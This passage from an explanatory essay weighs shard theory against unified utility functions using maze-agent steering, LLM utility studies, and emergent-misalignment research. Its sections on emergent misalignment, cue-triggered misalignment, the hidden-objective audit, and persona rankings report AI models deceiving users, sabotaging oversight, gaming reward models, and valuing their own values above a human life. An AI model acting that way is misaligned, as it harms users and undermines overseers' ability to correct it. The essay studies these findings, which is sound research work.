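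Each vector works in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector doesn't make the mouse pursue cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector doesn't make it pursue the corner less. The two vectors can be used together, though. When the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the corner, and each effect was about as strong as it was alone.

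The method also works on other networks. Before trying the cheese vector on the fourteen sister networks, Turner gave an 80% chance that it would clearly work on at least seven. It worked on every network that ever goes out of its way for cheese, though only ambiguously on the one from the 2-by-2 setting.

The vectors combine without interference, as one would expect if two influences feed separately into the mouse's choice. The mouse can also still navigate when the team suppresses its interest in cheese, as one would expect if values and skills are separable. Neither finding rules out a single utility function with two terms, and both interpretations assume that the vectors act on values.

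### Goal or belief?

A reader of the first write-up asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation when it could instead hold the mouse's belief about where the cheese is.

The team gave two answers. The first was that several channels encode the cheese's position and each seems to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so each acts as a gate to a different computation. Turner's was that any motivation must eventually break down into parts that are not themselves motivations. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the whole chain of computation that draws the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese, including any link that carries the cheese's position.

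Turner's answer is a fair point about words, but it drops the distinction between beliefs and values, which matters for controlling an agent. The critic replied that editing a smarter agent's values might reliably control it, but editing its beliefs wouldn't, because the same false belief could lead to many different plans. Turner agreed, and said he was more interested in how learned motivations are structured than in this kind of control.

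The evidence mostly favours the critic's reading of the edits. In several mazes, subtracting the cheese vector makes the mouse behave exactly as it does when there is no cheese. A vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, which fits the signal "there is cheese here" better than a general desire for cheese. This reading also explains why adding the vector does nothing, since the network already detects the cheese. In a few mazes, however, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese lead to different behaviour. Still, the team's own summary described the channels as "passing messages about where the cheese is" to goal-directed circuits later in the network.

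The top-right vector is open to the same doubt. Mini and colleagues suggested that it raises the priority of going to the corner. But when Turner took the vector from a small maze and added it in a large one, the mouse went to the middle of the large maze. Small mazes sit in the centre of the picture with solid wall around them, so a small maze's top-right corner lies near the middle of a large maze. If the vector only raised the corner's priority, the mouse should have gone to the large maze's own corner. The vector seems at least partly to encode the corner's location.

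The question is hard to settle in the maze because the mouse has only one use for knowing where the cheese is. A test needs a second use, which the mouse would have in a task where it must sometimes avoid the cheese.

A later experiment on the same network gives shard theory some indirect support. With the inner walls removed, cheese changed the mouse's movements only when the mouse was fairly near it. Yet probes detected the presence of cheese almost perfectly in most layers, however far away the mouse was. So the network has information about distant cheese but doesn't act on it, as contextual activation predicts. However, distance also lowers the payoff for any mouse that discounts future rewards, and an empty maze is very unlike the ones in training.

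The edits therefore locate an input to the mouse's cheese-seeking, but not where the network weighs cheese against the corner. The evidence that this weighing depends on context still comes mainly from the mouse's behaviour.

### Would a stronger learner go only for the cheese?

Another critic argued that the network was too weak to show anything about capable agents. In this critic's view, describing a system as a pure cheese-finder becomes simpler and more accurate as the system improves, and becomes better than the shard description by the time the system reaches human level, or even earlier. The critic proposed training DreamerV3 on the same mazes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced this algorithm, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to train its policy. The paper reports that DreamerV3 handles more than 150 tasks with the same settings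 and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch.

The original mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of the test mazes in the team's first batch. The critic offered to bet at even odds that a DreamerV3 agent with the same training would reach the cheese more than 90% of the time, and at odds implying a 20% chance that it would do so more than 99% of the time. Turner would have been "somewhat surprised" by the first result and "very surprised" by the second, but wanted to read about the algorithm before naming odds. The two did not agree on terms in that exchange.

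Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. It wouldn't be difficult, since the code for DreamerV3 and the maze is public, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the task in a simpler form called Cheese in the Corner.

Turner had some evidence that more capacity alone wouldn't change the outcome. A network with a quarter as many channels per layer also learned to reach the cheese every time in training, so the team's network already had more capacity than the task required. The breadth of training matters more. Langosco and colleagues found that the mouse relied on location until the region containing the cheese became quite large, and Turner found a few mazes where even the 15-by-15 mouse went up and to the right instead of to the cheese. When the critic suggested placing the training cheese on 25 fixed squares throughout the maze, Turner agreed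 that this might well produce something closer to a mouse that seeks cheese everywhere.

The two sides therefore disagreed less than the offer of a bet suggests. If a DreamerV3 mouse always found the cheese, that would show that a better learner can pick out the intended goal from the same narrow training, which would be a reason not to read much into this network's divided behaviour. It wouldn't refute shard theory in general, because a shard for cheese could activate in every maze. If the mouse still went to the corner, it would be much less plausible that the original network behaved as it did because it was too weak.

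### Other game-playing agents

A later study examined an agent with several targets in Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The researchers trained a smaller network than the mouse's, with five convolutional layers, and expected to find particular channels for particular targets, as in the maze.

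They found instead that the targets shared channels. As the agent approached a target, activations in these channels followed almost the same course whichever target it was, with correlations above 0.93, and differed mainly in overall level. In a test maze with no locks and one target in each of four arms, the agent went first to the blue key 93% of the time. Shifting every activation in one layer changed which target it went to first but left it able to navigate. Adding 4.8 sent it first to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it first to the red key 52% of the time.

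The activation levels seem to reflect how much of the game remains. They are strongly negative in regions the agent has yet to visit and rise towards zero as it collects each key. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze, the agent went to the fourth arm every time. In further tests with the targets shuffled, zeroing the activations in a region kept the agent away from it, whatever the region contained.

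These results are mixed evidence for shard theory. The agent's preference for the blue key in a maze without locks looks like a contextual habit from training, since a planner with the gem as its only goal would go straight to the gem. But the network has no separate set of channels for each target that researchers could remove individually, and sparse dictionaries trained on the same layers didn't find one either. The keys are also successive steps in one task, so this agent may be less likely to represent them separately than an agent rewarded for unrelated things in different places. Steering by a constant may also push the network into states that never occur in normal play, so the zeroing experiment is better evidence of how the network usually works.

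Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied many agents' choices between goals without examining the agents' internals. They trained maze agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them further on a second object. They then let each agent choose between pairs of objects, including unfamiliar ones, in 100 mazes per pair. They gave each object a score and converted the scores into choice probabilities with the exponential rule used in the weighted model of the mouse.

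The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the pairs held out from the fitting. Training had not required the agents' preferences among unfamiliar objects to be this consistent.

That result fits a single fixed standard, but the experiment wasn't designed to reveal contextual weights. It pools each agent's choices between two objects over 100 random mazes, so any effect of distance or position would largely average out. The mouse that chooses between the cheese and the corner could also get a stable pair of scores this way, even though its choice varies from maze to maze.

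Brown and Young's results on training history support shard theory more directly. Agents still valued what they had learned to value in the first stage after the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, they learned to value the new feature less. Brown and Young reproduced these effects with a simple model in which an object's score is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the goal's score until it reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4 and shape gains value three times as fast as colour. Training on a red cross gives 1 to red and 3 to the cross shape. If the agent then trains on a black cross, the shape already supplies 3, so the remaining 1 splits into 0.25 for black and 0.75 more for the shape. Black would have gained 1 if the agent had trained on the black cross from the start. The red cross now scores 4.75 and the black cross 4, so the model predicts that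 the agent will still choose the red one 68% of the time.

Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 numbers to 298 agents in this way. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the preferences of agents with two. This is good evidence that researchers can use an agent's training to predict what it will pursue, at least in simple mazes. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order mattered less than shard theory's emphasis on which values form first might suggest.

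*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found that training can produce an agent that plans, a question these experiments leave open. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. It has no built-in world model or search procedure, but its network repeats its computation three times before each move.

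The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, as expected if the agent uses the extra time to improve a plan.

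Bush and colleagues then changed the network's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the activations to make the network represent the long route as its plan. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent walked the long way and solved the level in 98.8% of attempts, and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

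The result weakens the view that agents trained by reward learn only shallow rules. Turner replied to the DreamerV3 critic that a deep convolutional network could hardly learn an explicit search for paths, but Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network of that general kind as well. Shard theory allows for a learned planner, which shards can share. However, the Sokoban agent has only one goal, so the experiment does not show what such a planner does when training has rewarded the agent for different things in different contexts. A direct test would combine the two designs by training a planning agent to pursue one goal in one kind of level and another goal elsewhere.

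## What has been found inside language models

Shard theory applies less directly to a language model than to a mouse in a maze, because the mouse learned everything it does from reward. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it, partly by reinforcement, to behave as an assistant. To predict text well, it must be able to continue the lines of a nurse, a con artist or a cruel king. If a model seems to value honesty in one conversation and cruelty in another, reinforcement may have built both values, or the model may be imitating two characters from its training text.

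This makes it hard to test on a finished model whether past reinforcement predicts which value is active. Fine-tuning offers a better test. Researchers train a finished model further on a small dataset they choose, so they know what the new training strengthened.

### One ranking of 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence for a single utility function comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. The prompt asked which state the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the question, usually ten times, to estimate the probability that a model prefers state $x$ to state $y$.

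They then looked for one set of utilities that would reproduce all these probabilities. In their Thurstonian model, an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, which gives

$$\Pr(\text{model picks } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

with $\Phi$ denoting the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has a mean of 1, $y$ has a mean of 0.2 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose $x$ about 79% of the time.

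Unlike Shah's recipe, which turns any behaviour into a utility function, this fit can fail, because it has only two numbers for each of the 500 outcomes to account for preferences across 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on comparisons left out of the fit, and accuracy rose steadily with the models' general ability. Larger models also chose more decisively. The chance of finding a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, fell below 1% in the largest models. The models also came to value gambles at close to the average utility of their possible results, as an expected utility maximiser would.

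The basic result has held up on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four domains, including religions and public policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case.

Mazeika and colleagues also gave models one outcome at a time, recorded the models' activations, and trained linear probes on them to predict each outcome's mean utility and variance. The probes accounted for small models' choices poorly, but for large models they did almost as well as utilities fitted to the choices without using activations. The researchers concluded that large models contain representations of utility.

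These results are evidence against the idea that a model's stated preferences are unrelated answers. They are much weaker evidence against contextual values, because nearly all the choices came from the same bare question. In the weighted model, an agent's preferences in context $x$ depend on $\sum_i g_i(x)\,v_i(a)$, which gives each option $a$ a fixed score once $x$ is fixed. So an agent whose values changed greatly between contexts would still produce a consistent ranking if researchers asked it everything in a single context.

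Mazeika and colleagues varied the prompt by translating it into other languages, adding typos, rewording the question, relabelling the options and placing the question after long software logs. The model's preference rankings stayed highly correlated across these variations, but none of the variations gave the model a different task to do while it chose.

### The same choices in other settings

A widely discussed finding in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this came from forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives in every pair of eleven countries on two scales. It again valued lives in some countries above others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but when a five-point scale let it answer "no preference",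 it did so for every pair.

The same model can give both answers. If GPT-4o picks one country over another 55 times in 100, forced choices will turn that slight lean into a ranking, even though the model would rate the two countries equal if given that option. Forced choices can still detect indifference, however. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model with no preference tends to give the same letter, "A" or "B", whichever outcome is listed first, so averaging over both orders gives 50–50. GPT-4o's ranking of countries therefore probably reflects some real lean, and its neutral answers may reflect training to say that all lives matter equally. Khan and colleagues' experiment shows that the answer format can determine whether the lean appears at all.

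They also varied the model's role. Five models, prompted to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, compared two versions of a cover letter rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The role significantly changed the ratings for three of the six pairs of values and had no clear effect on the other three.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of contextual values with this method. The researchers asked five models to make the same choices among 50 outcomes in five settings: in answer to a bare question, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason at some length before choosing. The researchers then fitted a separate utility function in each setting and compared the functions.

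| Comparison between settings | Result |
|---|---|
| Average correlation between rankings of all 50 outcomes | 0.96 |
| Outcomes whose rank differs significantly between at least two settings | 60.8% |
| Largest exchange rate between two outcomes divided by the smallest, for the median pair | 2.47 |
| Typical change in that exchange rate from one setting to another | 1.55 times |

The high correlation is weaker evidence for a single standard than it looks, because almost any standard would rank a cure for Alzheimer's disease above a nuclear war. Most of the disagreement was about animals, human lives and the model's own fate. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for two regions when writing the video script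 and for none in the other settings.

The figure of 2.47 overstates the effect, because noise alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. But noise doesn't explain all of it. In a companion experiment on how models compare countries, changing the setting produced significant differences in 37% of tests on one Llama model, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the prompt and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's sampling.

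These results suggest one broad ranking whose details depend on context, which is roughly what the weighted model would produce if most weights changed only a little. But a good school essay and a good video script argue for different things, so a model could also produce these results by keeping its own values fixed and choosing whatever its imagined author would choose. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. It is also unknown which past training attached which priorities to Reddit posts, so the experiment doesn't test whether training history predicts the shifts.

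### Whether stated preferences affect behaviour

If a utility function governed a model's behavior, the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Judges who could not see the promise then compared the two entries.

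Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect differences in effort. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, its work won 76.8% of comparisons. When success would fund something harmful, its work won only 40.5% against a version with no sponsor.

The null result counts against the view that the fitted utilities are goals the model pursues everywhere. It fits contextual values better, since a preference that appears in a questionnaire may be inactive while the model writes an essay. But a unified agent might also ignore the promise if it doubted that the sponsor existed or that a slightly better essay would change anything. The models did not simply skip over the promise, since harmful causes had an effect. They may have reacted to those causes because developers train models to avoid helping with harm.

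Other experiments do find that models' preferences affect what they do. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long a model kept working on a task that would produce a donation depended on the recipient. In some conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept going so long that 106 of its 850 runs hit the 300-turn limit. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found stable preferences such as a dislike of tedium. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

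So a model's preferences somewhat influence what it chooses to do and how long it keeps at it, but have no detectable influence on how well it writes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' stated preferences to predict their moves in the final round of several games, where no later rounds could affect the decision. In every game, every model took more for itself than its stated preferences predicted. A single utility function fitted to the stated preferences therefore mispredicts the model's moves in the game. A function fitted to both would have to treat being in a game as part of the outcome.

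### Readable utilities and the machinery of choice

A probe can accurately recover a model's utilities from something the model represents but doesn't use in choosing. The probes in *Utility Engineering* may have done this, for example by relying on whether an outcome involves deaths. Mazeika and colleagues can't rule this out, because they read the model's activations but didn't alter them.

Gilg and colleagues tested their preference direction by adding it to Gemma's activations and by removing it. As already described, adding it strongly controlled which task the model chose. When they removed it, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98–99% of cases, even at the layer where adding it worked best. Removing a random direction disturbed its choices more. The preference direction is therefore enough to push Gemma towards a task, but Gemma doesn't need it to choose.

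In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a similar probe predicted the utilities even more accurately, but steering with it hardly affected choices. At the strength tested on both models, steering moved the probability of choosing a task by 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. The Qwen trial used only ten pairs of tasks and steered one layer at a time, so it may have missed a more distributed mechanism. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a model that had to follow one of two conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the two cases scored only 0.156 when used for steering, while another direction reached 0.530.

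A preference read from a model's activations may also be a record of a decision the model has already made. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma choose between two tasks. They then replaced its activations at the end of the user's message with those from a prompt that listed the tasks in the opposite order. This flipped Gemma's choice in about 57% of cases. In a smaller follow-up, they copied the activations into prompts where both tasks were different, and about 31% of choices still flipped. Part of what Gemma stores there must therefore mean something like "pick the second option", whatever that option is.

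Shard theory predicts this kind of redundancy, but a single utility function spread over many directions would also keep working if one were removed. The results are still evidence against the simplest unified design, in which one stored number per option determines the choice and researchers could change every preference by editing those numbers.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The strongest evidence that one variable can govern a model's conduct in many contexts comes from fine-tuning. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user made it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated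 the effect on GPT-4o and found increases of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 points on a general alignment test.

This result did not obviously follow from the formation argument. Training on coding tasks should mainly strengthen computations that run during coding. If the model's values were scattered and learned separately, its views on history or medicine should have stayed roughly the same.

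Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what had changed inside the models. They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. Training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance or several other subjects also produced it, as did training a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The reinforcement learning result matters more for shard theory, because the model had to find the bad answers itself and received only a score for each one.

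The researchers searched inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a common form of sparse dictionary learning, which split a middle layer's activations into 2.1 million features. They compared how active each feature was before and after the harmful training, on 44 questions designed to reveal misalignment. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity increased most, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

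The feature that steered misalignment most effectively was one they called "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. This was expected, because the search kept only features that steer misalignment. It is more informative that the feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, whatever bad advice had produced the misalignment. The reasoning models sometimes described the character they had adopted, such as a "bad boy persona".

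Later work suggests that the character comes from ordinary text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. Among a million web documents, the texts most closely connected with these features were stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The fine-tuning apparently could make the model more likely to play a character it had already learned in pretraining, without having to build a malicious value.

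The change inside the model can also be small. Wang and colleagues built on evidence from Soligo and colleagues, among others, that a few directions in a model's activations can account for broad changes in behaviour. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), earlier researchers produced emergent misalignment by training a single rank-1 adapter, an add-on that can change a layer's output along only one direction.

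However, the effect varies more than we would expect if a single setting controlled whether a model was good or evil. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as broad but uneven across questions. They found that activations recorded before the harmful training partly predicted which questions the model would later answer badly. Wang and colleagues also trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks. It became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

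### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues come closest to changing a value in one context and measuring the effect in others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of recipes. Recipes with fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. They then asked the model questions unrelated to recipes, each in an ordinary version and a version set at sea.

When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. These rates are low, but the advice on making money wasn't about food, so the model had learned more than a rule for poisoning fish dishes.

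The effect was much larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models the same questions, unrelated to programming, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model and share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
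| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Further training on good behaviour did not reliably remove the problem. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 harmless examples were enough to repair a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained such models on up to 10,000 helpful and honest conversations. The models then looked aligned on the standard questions but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled code. The earlier repair may have looked complete because nobody tested it with code-like prompts.

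In inoculation prompting, developers add a statement to the training prompt that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as permission to cheat on a coding test, so that the model doesn't learn to misbehave without permission. Dubiński and colleagues found that the method worked on standard questions, but that similar statements later triggered misalignment even when they meant the opposite. These models responded partly to the prompt's resemblance to their training data, whereas an agent that weighed what its instructions asked for should behave better after being told to behave well.

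This is the best evidence from language models for shard theory's claim that past training predicts which values are active. The researchers knew the training history, used it to choose the cues, and found bad behaviour mainly when those cues appeared. Formatting an answer as Python doesn't make harming a user any more worthwhile, so a utility function over outcomes would not predict the change in behaviour unless it included the answer's format.

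Two things limit this support for shard theory. First, most of these experiments trained the model to imitate examples and used no reward, so they are evidence about reinforcement only in the broad sense of the word. Second, the cue may work by changing what the model believes. A model that saw two kinds of answer in training could treat the Python format as evidence about which kind of character is speaking, and then act as that character would.

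### One persona variable or many values

Several findings suggest that a model's character might be a single variable that governs its conduct everywhere. Gilg and colleagues describe work by Runjin Chen and colleagues on persona vectors, directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy that researchers can use to predict and steer a model's behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ties the default helpful character to one direction in a model's activations. If one variable changes a model's honesty, politics and medical advice together, the model's values are less scattered than shard theory suggests.

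The character a model plays depends on context. *The Assistant Axis* reports that deliberate prompting can push a model out of its default character, and that the model can also drift out of it in some ordinary conversations. A model that is kind as one character and cruel as another does not apply the same standard in every context.

The weighted model can express both points. Suppose context affects an agent's values only through one number $z(x)$, which measures how far the agent has moved from its default character. The weights are then $g_i(z(x))$. They still change with context, as shard theory claims, but they can't change independently. Any two contexts with the same $z$ must produce the same preferences, and one edit to $z$ must shift every value that depends on it. Under the original theory, each value could instead have its own history and triggers.

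A single dimension probably can't capture how a model's preferences differ between the characters it plays. Gilg and colleagues measured how Gemma ranked 500 tasks under its default character and 15 others. The two most important dimensions of difference together accounted for only 52% of the variation. The researchers wrote the characters to be varied, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist, so ordinary use may involve fewer dimensions. But a single scale from good to evil could not explain why the mathematician and the slacker prefer different tasks.

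The effect of editing Gemma also depended on the character it was playing. When the prompt set up an evil character, adding the preference direction raised the average evil rating of its answers from 3.1 to 4.9. The same edit to the default assistant left that rating at the bottom of the scale. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 95% under the evil character, but only to 45% under the default one. The edit seems to have strengthened whatever the current character favoured, which is consistent with the direction working as a tally.

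Training a character into the weights may separate it further. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist and trained one probe on the sadist's preferences and another on the default assistant's. Each probe predicted its own character's preferences well (correlations of 0.71 for the sadist and 0.94 for the assistant) but not the other character's (−0.10 and 0.05). This favours separate values over one shared standard. But on a smaller Llama model, a probe trained on the default assistant also worked on all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. It isn't yet clear whether the difference comes from the model's size, its architecture or the kind of training.

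The persona findings also partly fit the subagent picture. A character such as a villain comes with beliefs, aims and ways of speaking, which makes it more like a whole agent than a juice shard. But it uses the same network as every other character, so it isn't a separate planner. None of these experiments tested whether an inactive character can plan or try to become active, as a true subagent might.

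### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers in the emergent misalignment experiments knew what they had trained into the model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, tests whether people who haven't been told can find out. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A reward model is a system that grades answers during training in place of a human. They first taught the language model about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them.

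The model also exploited other errors on the list, though training had never rewarded it for doing so. Separate habits, each strengthened by its own rewards, would not have extended to these errors. The model had to combine learned information about reward models with a general tendency to produce what they score highly. This is closer to a single objective that works through a world model than to a collection of habits, although a planner-like shard could produce the same behavior.

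Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. They searched the model's training data, analysed its activations with sparse autoencoders and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. The team that failed had no access to the weights or the training data.

The audit shows that training can install an objective that applies across many tasks and that researchers can find it. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary training produces, because Marks and colleagues designed both the documents and the rewards around a single theme. The theme also made the search easier, because a team that found one odd habit could look in the training data for what that habit had in common with others. The fish recipes would be harder to detect, because a team that never mentioned the sea might see no odd behaviour to investigate.

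## Arguments that contextual values would merge

Even if an agent's values depend on context when training ends, they may not stay that way. An agent with conflicting values wastes time and resources, and a capable one might notice this and change how it makes decisions. Turner accepts much of this argument. He disagrees with other researchers mainly about how far the change would go and which values would survive it.

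### Dogs and diamonds

Turner's example is an agent that cares about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others. Sometimes the dog value activates at work, and the agent daydreams about dogs instead of doing its job. To use invented numbers, suppose the agent works 40 hours a week at $25 an hour. It spends 60% of its income on diamonds, at $150 each, and 40% on looking after dogs, at $50 per dog.

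| Policy | Weekly income | Diamonds | Dogs looked after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daydream for 10 of the 40 hours | $750 | 3 | 6 |
| Work throughout | $1,000 | 4 | 8 |

Unless the agent values daydreams for their own sake, the first policy is worse by the standards of both values.

The agent also loses if its willingness to trade dogs for diamonds depends on where it is. Suppose that at a jeweller's it gives up looking after four dogs for one more diamond, and at a shelter it gives up one diamond to look after two more dogs. Starting from 4 diamonds and 8 dogs, it leaves the jeweller's with 5 and 4, and then leaves the shelter with 4 and 6. It has lost two dogs and gained nothing. No fixed utility function that counts more dogs as better would accept both trades. One function that fits the agent's normal spending is

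$$U = 0.6\,\ln(\text{diamonds}) + 0.4\,\ln(\text{dogs})$$

An agent that maximises it turns down the jeweller's offer, but an agent whose weights shift to 0.8 and 0.2 at the jeweller's and to 0.3 and 0.7 at the shelter accepts both offers.

The general argument runs as follows:

1. Values that activate in different contexts interfere with each other and waste resources.
2. Some other policy would yield more by the standards of every value involved.
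3. A capable agent can notice this and change how it decides.
4. Its values favour the change, so it moves towards one consistent standard.

Step 1 assumes that each value is about something that matters outside the context that activates it. The agent at the jeweller's loses because its dog value concerns all dogs, including those it will meet later at the shelter. The mouse goes to the cheese in grey mazes and to the corner in blue ones. If its cheese value concerns only cheese in grey mazes, nothing that happens in a blue maze is a loss by that value's standard. A reflex doesn't favour any policy, because it doesn't predict outcomes.

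Turner gives a reason to expect the self-knowledge in step 3. Someone who wants pretzels only when pretzels are nearby will wrongly predict that they will walk past the bag and out of the house, unless they know how seeing pretzels affects them. An agent trained to predict what it will observe next therefore has to learn which situations activate which of its values. This knowledge doesn't by itself let the agent change those values, but an agent that can't edit its own weights might still follow rules it has set itself or influence what it learns in later training.

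Step 4 is a stronger conclusion than the first three steps support. An agent can stop wasting resources and still have gaps in its preferences, so it need not acquire a complete utility function. The pressure towards consistency is strongest where the waste is large and frequent.

### Turner's yardstick and Dai's replies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, asked Turner whether a shard-based agent would eventually become something like an expected utility maximiser. Turner agreed that "a wide range of shard-based mind-structures" would, given time and enough ability to modify themselves. But he called this a fairly mild claim, because he thinks of a utility function as a measure the agent creates to help it make decisions, rather than something the agent exists to maximise.

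Turner draws two conclusions from this. First, the agent uses its existing values to judge any proposed utility function by its foreseeable results. For example, its dog and diamond values would weigh against adopting a function if the agent could foresee that maximising it would fill half the universe with tiny objects that barely count as dogs and the other half with tiny objects that barely count as diamonds. Second, the agent would become consistent mainly in situations it expects to meet. In the example of the two trades, an agent that accepts both loses two dogs, worth $100. If working out a consistent rule takes an hour and so costs $25 in lost pay, the effort is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of meeting both offers is more than one in four.

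Dai asked why the agent wouldn't go further and adopt an explicit utility function that fully represented both values. That would guarantee that the values never interfered with each other again, even in situations nobody had foreseen. It would also make merging with other agents of the same kind easier. Dai wasn't certain of this outcome but thought it was the best guess about what advanced AI will eventually look like.

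Dai also gave three reasons for concern even if Turner is right about the yardstick. The shards might choose a bad utility function by mistake, since individual shards need not be very intelligent. The function might suit the AI but not people, unless the AI's values matched human ones in relative strength as well as in kind. Competition might also force AI systems to become more like maximisers before they were ready, or to build other AI that was more competitive but riskier, much as people find it hard to stop their own AI race.

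Turner's point about foreseeable results is a good answer to the idea that an agent would knowingly adopt a function its values reject. It is a weaker answer to Dai's worry about mistakes, which are usually results the agent didn't foresee. An explicit function covers unexpected situations only because it produces an output in them without anyone checking whether that output is sensible. The formula above counts dogs, for example, but someone still has to decide whether a robot dog is one. In such a case, an agent could set aside Turner's yardstick, but not a function it had committed itself to.

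### Bargaining among values

Turner's 2022 essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes one way values could merge. Turner imagines training an AI to make large numbers of diamonds. The AI first learns to predict data and imitate people. It then earns reward for completing tasks that end near a diamond, from walking across a room to winning at chess. Turner expects it to develop a strong diamond shard, along with shards for power, reward, games and human approval.

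The diamond shard has several subshards, including one for seeing diamonds. When diamonds are close by, that subshard might make the AI go and look at them and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If the AI acquired the 100 first, it could still look at the nearby ones afterwards. Turner expects the AI to modify itself to remove such conflicts, in what he calls a "values handshake" among its shards, and to end up with one utility function that is active in every context.

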